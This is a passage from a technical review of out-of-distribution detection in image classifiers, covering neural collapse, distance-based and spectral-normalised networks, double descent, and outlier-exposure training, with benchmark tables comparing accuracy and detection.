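If each class cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, an OOD input at distance 0.5 from the nearest corner looks like an ordinary member of that class. With tighter clusters, whose standard deviation is 0.1, the same input lies five standard deviations away, and a distance score rejects it easily.

But the training that tightens the clusters may also move the OOD input. If its distance from the corner shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, it is again one standard deviation away and lies inside the tighter cluster. NC1 is the same whether or not the OOD input moves, because its formula contains only ID features.

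Liu and Qin argue that training usually leaves OOD inputs behind. Only training images contribute to the loss, so only they have to line up with the class weights and move far enough from the origin to form the simplex. For example, an OOD image with some features of two classes might land halfway between two corners of the triangle. It would then be half as far from the origin as the corners and at an angle of 60° to each. Their detector, NCI, uses both differences:

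$$S=\lVert w_c\rVert\cos\!\big(w_c,\,h-\mu_G\big)+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class, and $\alpha$ weights the size of the features. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD data, NCI had an AUROC of 94.44% after 50 epochs, compared with 91.27% for MSP. Full collapse comes much later, so a detector can use the geometry before collapse is complete.

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, but the argument is weaker for near-OOD inputs, which may share every feature the classifier uses. For example, when the earlier cat and vehicle classifier is tested on dogs, a tighter cat cluster might also contain the dogs.

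Features can also shrink without collapsing. Dividing all features by ten reduces their variance a hundredfold but leaves NC1 unchanged. The recipes that weakened detection in Krumpl and colleagues' ResNet-50s all reduced total variance. But MixUp reduced the features' effective dimension, the number of directions over which they spread, by about a quarter, while TorchVision 2 doubled it. Neither total variance nor effective dimension alone predicts how well a network detects OOD inputs.

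### Controlling collapse layer by layer

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) deliberately changed the degree of collapse because they wanted one network that could both detect unfamiliar classes and supply features for learning them. They call the second ability OOD generalisation. To measure it, they freeze the network and train a small classifier on its features to recognise the classes of an OOD dataset. That classifier's test error is the transfer error, which is separate from the network's ID test error.

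Harun and colleagues first compared the layers of a VGG17, a plain convolutional network. The more collapsed layers detected OOD inputs better but transferred worse. Across layers and four OOD datasets, NC1, which is lower when features are more collapsed, had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. They concluded that one set of features cannot serve both purposes well, and split the network into two parts.

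The first part, the encoder, has to keep its features spread out. Harun and colleagues add an entropy term to its training loss. For a batch of $N$ images with encoder features $\bar z_n$ scaled to length one, the term is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert\Big)$$

As the features of two images in the batch get closer, the logarithm falls without limit and the penalty grows, so the features of a class cannot shrink to one point. The encoder also replaces batch normalisation, which uses statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which rescales each image's features separately.

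The second part, the projector, is two layers between the encoder and the final classification layer, and it has to collapse. Harun and colleagues set its weights to a simplex, freeze them during training and scale the output to length one. They expected the fixed weights not to harm ID classification, because collapsed layers tend towards a simplex anyway.

The ID dataset was ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes, 126,689 training images and 5,000 test images. The eight OOD datasets were NINCO, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, STL-10, and four sets of photographs, of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. Detection used the energy score. The table compares ordinary networks with networks that use the whole method. Its last two columns are averages over the OOD datasets.

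| Network | ID test error | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 12.18% | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| VGG17, controlled | 12.62% | 41.85% | 65.10% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 15.38% | 49.42% | 97.40% |
| ResNet-18, controlled | 16.14% | 47.72% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 31.78% | 52.68% | 90.17% |
| ViT-Tiny, controlled | 32.04% | 52.63% | 83.16% |

The trade-off in this work is between detection and transfer to new data. FPR95 fell by 7 to 30 points, while ID test error rose in all three networks, by 0.44, 0.76 and 0.26 percentage points. On 5,000 test images, that is 22, 38 and 13 extra mistakes, few enough that differences between training runs might account for some of them.

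Within the controlled networks, low ID error and good detection even occurred together. The VGG17's projector had an ID error of 12.62% and an FPR95 of 65.10%, while its encoder was worse on both, at 15.52% and 87.62%. The encoder did better only on transfer, with an error of 41.85% against the projector's 66.36%.

The gains in detection are relative to weak baselines. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score did no better than guessing on the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18. All the networks used label smoothing, which may have contributed. The controlled VGG17 still accepted 99.04% of the aircraft photographs as in-distribution, so its tight clusters did not let it detect every kind of OOD input. The ImageNet-R dataset contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, so some of its "unseen" classes may be ones the network was trained on.

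Harun and colleagues attribute the better detection to stronger collapse. Their tests of single components on the VGG17 support this only in part:

| Projector | ID test error | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 12.62% | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Trainable instead of fixed | 15.10% | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| Output not scaled to length one | 12.74% | 0.579 | 68.93% |
| No entropy term in the encoder | 13.46% | 0.260 | 67.46% |
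| Wider | 13.48% | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| One layer instead of two | 12.86% | 0.375 | 87.37% |

The trainable projector and the projector without scaling had weaker collapse and worse detection, as expected. The other three changes strengthened collapse but also worsened detection, in one case by 22 points. ViT-Tiny was another exception, because the method weakened its collapse, raising NC1 from 2.467 to 2.748, but improved its detection. Some other effect of the fixed projector must therefore matter too. The complete method had both the lowest ID error and the lowest FPR95 of the six, so none of these changes traded detection for accuracy.

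### Keeping features sensitive to unusual inputs

Other designs try to stop OOD inputs from landing on ID features in the first place. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this failure feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, which concerns ID features alone. Their network, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), replaces the softmax with an output layer based on distances, known as a radial basis function or RBF layer. For each class it computes

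$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $W_c$ a matrix for class $c$, $e_c$ the centre of that class, $n$ the number of entries in $e_c$, and $\sigma$ a constant that sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is also the OOD score. The values don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be close to zero for an input that fits no class. If an input's features move far from every centre, the score falls towards zero, whereas the softmax confidence of a ReLU network can rise towards one.

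Training pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its class and pushes them away from the others, while a moving average keeps the centres up to date. This gives the network no reason to place an OOD input far from the centres. DUQ therefore adds a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2-1\Big)^2$$

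The penalty grows if the output changes too quickly, which would harm generalisation, or too slowly, which would make the network insensitive to differences between inputs. In a two-dimensional test, a version that penalised only quick changes left the network confident in regions far from the data.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and house numbers as OOD data, van Amersfoort and colleagues found:

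| Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty ($\lambda=0.5$) | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The RBF layer alone left accuracy unchanged and made detection worse. Adding the penalty raised detection AUROC by 6.6 points but lowered accuracy by one point.

On a dataset of clothing images, with handwritten digits as OOD data, the RBF layer without the penalty raised AUROC from 84.3% to 94.8% at the same accuracy of 92.4%. Adding a small penalty ($\lambda=0.05$) raised AUROC to 95.5%, a gain within the variation between runs, and left accuracy unchanged. A large penalty ($\lambda=1$) made the network too sensitive, reducing AUROC to 93.4% and accuracy to 91.9%.

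Accuracy alone would give little reason to use the penalty when setting $\lambda$. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by how well the score separated correct predictions from mistakes on held-out ID images. This method needs no OOD data, and in their experiment the chosen value also gave good OOD detection.

Combining several ordinary networks avoided the loss of accuracy but required more computation. An ensemble of softmax networks reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was 93.3% with five networks and 94.2% with fifteen. One training epoch took 21 seconds for a single softmax network, 103 for DUQ with the penalty and 105 for five networks. Once trained, DUQ was only 25% slower than a single network and about four times as fast as the ensemble.

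Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty controls the output's sensitivity in only one direction at each input. In the earlier example of a classifier that ignores $x_2$, the output could have a slope of 1 along $x_1$ and 0 along $x_2$. The penalty would then be zero, but setting $x_2=1000$ would still not change the output. The penalty does help on CIFAR-10, but it does not mathematically guarantee that a network will respond to whatever makes an input unusual.

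SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) use spectral normalisation for the same purpose. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, then usually multiplies the result by a chosen constant. SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer for classification. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses these distributions to score inputs.

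Spectral normalisation works together with residual connections, which add the input of a block to its output. Suppose a block computes $f(x)=x+g(x)$, and normalisation ensures that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input, with $c<1$. Then for any two inputs

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side guarantees that inputs that differ in any direction stay different, which DUQ's penalty does not. But the guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, each block may halve a distance, so after eight blocks the lower bound is 1/256 of the original distance. If $c$ is 1 or more, the lower bound no longer guarantees any separation.

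The distance guarantee also cannot hold for a typical image classifier as a whole. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and no continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one can keep all inputs distinct. Even a perfect guarantee would only preserve distances between images' pixel values, which do not measure differences in meaning. Slightly brightening a photograph of a cat can change its pixels more than replacing the cat's face with a fox's. Good results from such networks are therefore not evidence that the distance guarantee produced them.

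### Does a larger network detect better?

Making a network wider changes both its test error and its feature geometry. As width grows, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit every training label. Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues asked whether detection follows the same pattern in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

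They first analysed a linear classifier with two classes, fitted by least squares to $n$ examples with normally distributed inputs. The classifier uses $p$ of the available input variables. They define an OOD risk, which is low when the classifier is confident on ID inputs and unsure on OOD inputs. Its upper and lower bounds both contain a noise term that is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p\le n-2,\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p\ge n+2$$

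With 100 examples, this factor is about 1 for 50 variables, 10 for 90 and 98 for 98. Beyond the threshold it falls again, to about 11 for 110 variables and 1 for 200. Near the threshold, the classifier can fit the noise in its training labels only by using extreme weights, which make its output erratic on both ID and OOD inputs. ID error and OOD risk therefore both peak there. OOD risk is not the same as AUROC, however, and the theorem covers only this simple model.

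The experiments used CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, trained with 20% of the labels scrambled. Accuracy showed double descent, as did AUROC for logit-based scores, but AUROC for some feature-based scores did not. The table compares the best small network below the interpolation threshold with the widest network of the same type, using CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

| Architecture | Accuracy, widest relative to small | AUROC of MSP, small to widest | AUROC of energy, small to widest |
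|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block convolutional network | 0.99 | 74.33% to 72.68% | 70.78% to 70.24% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 71.21% to 75.37% | 67.58% to 73.61% |
| Swin transformer | 1.07 | 61.89% to 65.44% | 55.52% to 66.92% |
| ViT | 0.89 | 65.18% to 62.96% | 63.08% to 66.79% |

Extra width improved both accuracy and detection in the ResNet-18 and the Swin transformer, but neither in the simple convolutional network. The widest ViT was 11% less accurate than the small one in relative terms. Its detection was worse with MSP but better with energy, so it shows a trade-off only with the energy score.

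Ben Ammar and colleagues found that changes in NC1 matched changes in detection better than changes in accuracy did. As width increased, collapse became stronger and detection with the energy score improved in the ResNet-18, the Swin transformer and the ViT, while in the convolutional network collapse became weaker and detection did not improve. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that four architectures are too few to establish a rule.

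The peak may rarely matter in practice, because the convolutional networks were trained for 4,000 epochs on partly wrong labels, conditions that bring out double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers improve with size, and that engineers should not expect it when they stop training early. The finding that a small network can be a good detector is more useful, because engineers whose hardware has limited memory do not necessarily have to accept worse detection.

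### Transformers, convolutional networks and pretraining

Vision transformers are often more accurate than convolutional networks, but Krumpl and colleagues tested four trained only on ImageNet and found that they detected OOD inputs no better on average than the ResNet-50s. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the detectors are suited to the activations typical of ResNets and may not work as well on other architectures.

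Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this match between detector and features in more detail in an analysis that first appeared in November 2025. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ViTs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They compared 22 scores using AUGRC instead of AUROC. AUGRC is the share of inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. They left misclassified ID images out of the OOD tests, so higher accuracy did not automatically improve the results.

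| OOD data | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on fine-tuned ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | Energy, and distances to class means or class boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Distances to class means, class boundaries or training examples | Size of the unusual part of the features, and related scores |

Reconstruction error measures how much of a feature vector is lost when a detector rebuilds it from the main patterns of variation in the training features. It doesn't depend on each class's features being tightly clustered, which helps explain why it suited the ViTs, whose features were much less collapsed than those of the VGG-13s. The average mismatch between class means and final-layer weights ranged from 0.85 to 1.27 across the four datasets for the ViTs, and from 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13s.

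The geometry also carried information about detector rankings that accuracy did not. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared pairs of networks and found that the detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. The correlations were still 0.32 to 0.59 after they controlled for ID performance.

They then used eight measurements of collapse to choose a shortlist of detectors for each network, without using any OOD data. A predictor fitted to VGG-13s and applied to ResNet-18s chose about eight of the 22 detectors for each network. The gap in performance between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. That comparison favors the shortlist because it sets the best of about eight detectors against one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the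 gap was about 36% smaller on near and mid data and 65% smaller on far data. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist, so its rules hold only between closely related convolutional networks.

We cannot tell from these results how much the transformer architecture contributes, because the ViTs were pretrained and the VGG-13s were not. Pretraining gives a network features for many objects and textures that its final task doesn't require. Some of these features can remain after fine-tuning and help a detector, while the network also becomes more accurate. This may be why pretrained networks did well on both accuracy and detection in the large ImageNet comparisons.

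As with ImageNet-21k, such results can mislead if the pretraining data contained the supposedly unseen classes. Suppose a network learns to tell wolves from dogs during pretraining, and an engineer then fine-tunes it on dog breeds and tests whether it detects wolves as out-of-distribution. A high AUROC shows that the network has kept its knowledge of wolves, but not how it would treat an animal missing from both datasets. Engineers usually cannot check which classes were in pretraining images collected from the web.

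Measuring how well a network detects classes it has never seen would require pretraining the same architecture with and without the OOD classes and comparing the two models' test error and AUROC.

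## What does training on outliers do to test error?

An engineer can train a classifier on outliers as well as ID images, using a loss that makes the network treat the two differently. These auxiliary outliers come from a collection separate from the OOD test data. This training often raises AUROC a great deal. Its effect on accuracy depends on the loss, the outliers and the training schedule, and has ranged from a drop of more than four points in some experiments to a gain of more than one in others.

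### Three losses

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the best-known method. Outlier exposure (OE) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on an outlier $\tilde x$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. Their results therefore don't show how much a stronger outlier term would reduce accuracy.

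"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" fine-tuned already trained image classifiers with outliers for ten epochs. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with every CIFAR image removed. The AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers could also reject emojis. Text classifiers improved too. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, AUROC for a film-review classifier rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

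Energy training, which Liu and colleagues proposed together with the energy score $S(x)$, raises that score on ID images and lowers it on outliers. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[S(\tilde x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[S(x)\big]\Big)$$

This penalty could decrease without limit as the two scores move apart, so the practical version sets a margin for each score and stops penalizing a score once it passes its margin.

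The third method assigns outliers to an extra class, $K+1$, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The trade-off then depends on how heavily the outliers are weighted in the loss. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, treats this extra class as a rough upper bound, because the engineers in that experiment know the OOD distribution and have labelled examples from it.

### Accuracy depends on the schedule

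In *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Wu, Jiang and colleagues examined how these losses affect accuracy. They used a wide residual network with CIFAR-10 as the training set and outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. They either fine-tuned an already trained network for ten epochs or trained a new one on both kinds of data for 100 epochs. They averaged AUROC over five test sets of images such as textures, scenes and house numbers.

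| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 95.11% | 90.82% |
| OE, fine-tuned | 95.23% | 98.40% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 95.88% | 98.78% |
| OE, from scratch | 94.88% | 98.97% |
| Energy, from scratch | 94.13% | 99.10% |

Networks trained from scratch with either method detect OOD inputs slightly better than fine-tuned ones but classify less accurately than the ordinary network. On 10,000 test images, the OE network makes 23 more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the energy-trained network makes 98 more. OE's loss of 0.23 percentage points could easily be chance. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.30 points between runs of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though of another architecture. Energy training's loss of 0.98 points is harder to attribute to chance.

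Wu and colleagues credit fine-tuning's small learning rate with protecting accuracy. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network fine-tuned for another ten epochs without outliers, so part of the improvement may come from more training. Fine-tuning lowers AUROC by about half a point or less on these far-OOD sets compared with training from scratch. The drop is larger on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, OE reached an AUROC of 93.04% after fine-tuning and 94.79% from scratch.

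### Do the gradients conflict?

Wu and colleagues propose three reasons why training on outliers can harm classification, and they call the first contradictory gradients. On an outlier, the gradient of the OE term with respect to the logit of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{OE}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\frac1K$$

Suppose a network with ten classes labels an outlier, say a school bus, "truck" with probability 0.91 and gives each other class 0.01. The gradient for the "truck" logit is $0.91-0.1=0.81$, so training lowers that logit. The gradient for the "cat" logit is $0.01-0.1=-0.09$, so training raises it. Wu and colleagues object that training should raise only the logit of a correct class, and no class is correct here.

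Although OE's outlier term raises the "cat" logit, at the level of the logits it cannot disturb classification any more than the energy term does. On the same outlier, the energy term has the gradient $p_i$, which is 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for "cat", so it lowers both logits. The two terms' gradients differ by the same 0.1 for every class, and shifting all logits equally changes no probability. Both terms therefore narrow the gap between "truck" and "cat" by 0.90 times the step size.

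A conflict can arise through the weights, which outliers and ID images share. Let $\tilde h$ be the features of the outlier and $h$ those of an ID image. Leaving out the biases, one step of size $\eta$ on the final layer changes the ID image's logits by

$$\Delta z_i=-\eta\,\Big(p_i-\frac1K\Big)\,\tilde h\cdot h$$

If the two feature vectors are orthogonal, a training step on the outlier leaves the ID image's logits unchanged. If the school bus shares wheels and windows with a real truck, so that $\tilde h\cdot h=1$, a step of 0.1 lowers the truck's correct logit by 0.081 and raises each of the others by 0.009. This may change the predicted label of a truck image near the decision boundary, but not that of a clear one. The loss of accuracy should therefore depend more on how closely the outliers resemble the training classes than on the sign of the gradient for unlikely classes.

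The ID term in energy training also conflicts with classification on images that the network misclassifies, because it raises each logit in proportion to its class probability. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up by 0.7 and the wrong one down by 0.6, closing the gap at a rate of 1.30. With $\lambda=0.1$, the energy term adds 0.03 to the correct logit and 0.06 to the wrong one, which slows the rate to 1.27. At this weight, the term only delays the correction. On images that the network already classifies correctly, it widens the gap between the correct logit and the others.

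### Logits, likelihoods and moving features

The second proposed cause is that these losses treat a logit as if it measured how likely the features are under a class. Suppose the features of class $i$ have a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. Up to constants that are the same for every class, the logit of the best linear classifier is then

$$z_i=\mu_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_i=\log p(h\mid i)+\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$$

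The last term is equal for all classes, so it doesn't affect the predicted label, but it matters a great deal for detection. With a single feature, a variance of 1 and a class mean of 2, a typical member at $h=2$ has a logit of 2 and a log-likelihood of 0, again leaving out the constant. An outlier at $h=6$ has a log-likelihood of −8 but a logit of 10, so it looks like the better member of the class by logit. This explains weak detection well, but it is not clear why it should raise test error.

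The third cause is that training sometimes moves the outliers' features through the training classes. Suppose two classes have means at −2 and 2, and an outlier starts at −5. OE trains the network to be undecided about outliers, which happens at 0, so the outlier has to pass through the class at −2. While it does, the classifier must be sure about an ID image and unsure about an outlier with almost the same features. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in a two-dimensional simulation of features. In plots of a trained network's features, OE had squeezed the outliers into the centre and stretched the ID clusters into thin shapes. A real network has hundreds of feature dimensions, and outliers may be able to go around a class instead of through it, so the simulation shows a possible mechanism but not how often it occurs.

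### A loss that improves both

To avoid all three problems, Wu and colleagues designed ICE (in-distribution compatible outlier exposure). It replaces the linear final layer with one based on distance,

$$g_i(h)=-(h-m_i)^\top(LL^\top)^{-1}(h-m_i)$$

where the network learns the class centres $m_i$ and the matrix $L$, which describes the spread of the classes. Ordinary cross-entropy on the scores $g_i$ trains the classification. Two further terms, weighted by $\lambda$, pull each ID image towards the centre of its class and push each outlier away from the centre nearest to it:

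$$L_{\text{ID}}=-g_y(h),\qquad L_{\text{outlier}}=-\log\Big(1-e^{\max_i g_i(\tilde h)}\Big)$$

The OOD score is $e^{\max_i g_i}$, which lies between 0 and 1. An outlier close to a centre, with $\max_i g_i=-0.1$, has a loss of 2.35, while one further out, at −3, has a loss of only 0.05. An outlier that is already far from every class therefore hardly affects training, and nothing draws it into the space between classes.

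Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, ICE had an accuracy of 96.38% and an AUROC of 99.16%. It made 26% fewer classification errors than the ordinary network and outperformed OE and energy training on both measures. Its AUROC was only 0.06 points higher than energy training's, so its advantage over that method was mainly in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ICE had an accuracy of 77.74% and an AUROC of 90.91%, compared with 76.01% and 75.56% for the ordinary network. However, its FPR95 was slightly worse than OE's (34.95% against 31.84%).

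These results count against the idea that better detection must cost accuracy, at least at the levels that OE and energy training reach. Wu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Final layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Linear | 94.13% | 99.10% |
| Energy | Distance | 93.95% | 99.14% |
| Binary cross-entropy | Linear | 95.81% | 99.02% |
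| ICE without $L_{\text{ID}}$ | Distance | 90.44% | 74.03% |
| ICE | Distance | 96.38% | 99.16% |

Changing only the final layer had almost no effect. Replacing only the loss with a binary cross-entropy that avoids contradictory gradients raised accuracy by 1.68 points, to above the ordinary network's, although this version still has the other two problems. Most of the improvement over energy training therefore comes from the loss. Accuracy and AUROC both collapsed without the term that pulls ID images to their centres.

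That last result doesn't show where ICE's extra accuracy comes from. Wu and colleagues think the outliers give the network new information, which helps it generalise. But pulling each class together might raise accuracy by itself. Training a network with the ID term but no outliers would have tested this.

### Controlling confidence on ID images

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already found that an additional ID term can recover accuracy. Their method, OECC, fine-tunes a finished network with the loss

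$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\Big(A-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max_k p_k(x)\big]\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{\tilde x}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac1K-p_k(\tilde x)\Big|$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on ID images and $A$ is the accuracy that the network had reached on its training data. The last term has the same aim as OE. The middle one keeps average confidence on ID images close to $A$. Its stated purpose is to prevent overconfidence, but it also stops the network from satisfying the outlier term by becoming unsure about everything.

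| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.65% | 89.27% | 75.73% | 73.11% |
| Outlier term only | 92.72% | 96.72% | 71.29% | 91.59% |
| Both terms | 93.86% | 98.40% | 73.14% | 91.80% |

Adding the confidence term improved both accuracy and detection on both datasets. It recovered somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less than half on CIFAR-100. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the remaining loss insignificant, but on CIFAR-100 it amounts to 259 more mistakes in 10,000 images, which many engineers would not accept without a good reason.

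### What an ideal classifier would learn

With unlimited data and capacity, none of the three losses would change a single label. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which had shown this for energy training, also derives the optimal solution for OE. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an input is ID and not one of the training outliers. The best OE classifier outputs

$$q(y\mid x)=r(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

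which mixes the true class probabilities with a uniform distribution. If $r=0.6$ and the true probabilities are 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "car", a ten-class network should output 0.52 and 0.16, and 0.04 for each other class. Truck stays on top. An optimal network with an extra class multiplies the true probabilities by $r(x)$ and gives the rest to the extra class, which also preserves their order.

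Under this formula, MSP in an OE network depends on both $r(x)$ and how clear the label is. An image with $r=0.9$ and two equally likely labels gets a confidence of 0.46. An input with $r=0.5$ that has a 0.95 probability of being a truck if it is ID gets 0.525, so it ranks as more ID-like. Ranking by MSP is worse than ranking by $r(x)$ alone at detecting the kind of outliers used in training, but the class information can help with other kinds.

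The same work used OpenImages, a large set of web photographs, as outliers because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. FPR95 is an average over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including artificial noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.16% | 53.01% | 77.16% | 67.57% |
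| Energy | 94.13% | 18.59% | 73.47% | 35.91% |
| OE | 95.06% | 15.20% | 77.19% | 35.03% |
| Extra class | 95.21% | 16.52% | 77.61% | 33.32% |
| Separate outlier output | 95.28% | 16.00% | 77.35% | 33.01% |

Energy training clearly lowers accuracy here and OE makes no real difference, although the accompanying text describes all the outlier methods as more accurate than ordinary training. The energy networks also had a different schedule, ten epochs of fine-tuning, so the loss function may not fully explain their lower accuracy. In contrast, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with energy raised accuracy.

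The last row of the table describes a network with the usual $K$ outputs plus one that only separates ID images from outliers. On CIFAR-100, combining the scores of two independent networks, one for each task, gave an FPR95 of 41.94%. When both tasks shared one network's features and the scores were combined in the same way, FPR95 dropped to 33.06% with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the tasks were not competing for capacity, since sharing should then have hurt at least one of them.

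### Which outliers should the network see?

The optimal classifier separates ID images from the outliers used in training, but a deployed classifier will also receive other kinds of OOD input. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. Outliers from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and real photographs raised it to 97.2%. They concluded that varied real images are enough, and that they need not be close to the training classes.

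Later results suggest that the match between training and test outliers matters more. In the OpenImages experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-100 network accepted 80.80% of held-out OpenImages photographs at the 95% threshold, and the OE network accepted 1.28%. On CIFAR-10 images, a near-OOD set, OE training raised the share accepted from 80.55% to 84.64%. Energy training raised it to 92.76%, close to the 95% expected from guessing. So a network can learn to recognise one source of outliers almost perfectly and become worse at detecting unfamiliar objects in images like its own training data. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this risk as overfitting to the covariate shift between datasets.

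In a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure (OE) with 300,000 random web images raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-10 from 93.41% to 98.57% but lowered accuracy from 95.45% to 94.16%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78.69% to 77.16%, and average AUROC rose by less than a point because gains on house numbers and textures only slightly outweighed losses on three other test sets.

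They then used harder benchmarks with larger images. The networks learned ImageNet classes, bird species, or models of cars and aircraft, and had to detect classes held back from training. The outliers came from either Places, a set of photographs of scenes, or YFCC15M, a set of some 15 million photographs from the web. The values are AUROCs with the maximum logit as the score. The "hard" unseen classes are those most similar to the known ones.

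| Unseen classes | Ordinary | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| Birds, hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |
| Cars, hard | 82.24% | 78.69% | 71.34% |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.55% | 79.19% | 66.63% |

OE helped a little on ImageNet when the outliers were scenes, and did harm almost everywhere else. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much the auxiliary outliers overlap with the OOD test images. For each OOD test image, they measured the distance in feature space to the most similar auxiliary outliers. The shorter this distance was for a test set, the better the OE network detected it. The test images' nearest neighbours were auxiliary outliers on the small benchmarks, but often not on the large ones. It is hard to see which general collection would contain images similar enough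 to an unseen species of bird.

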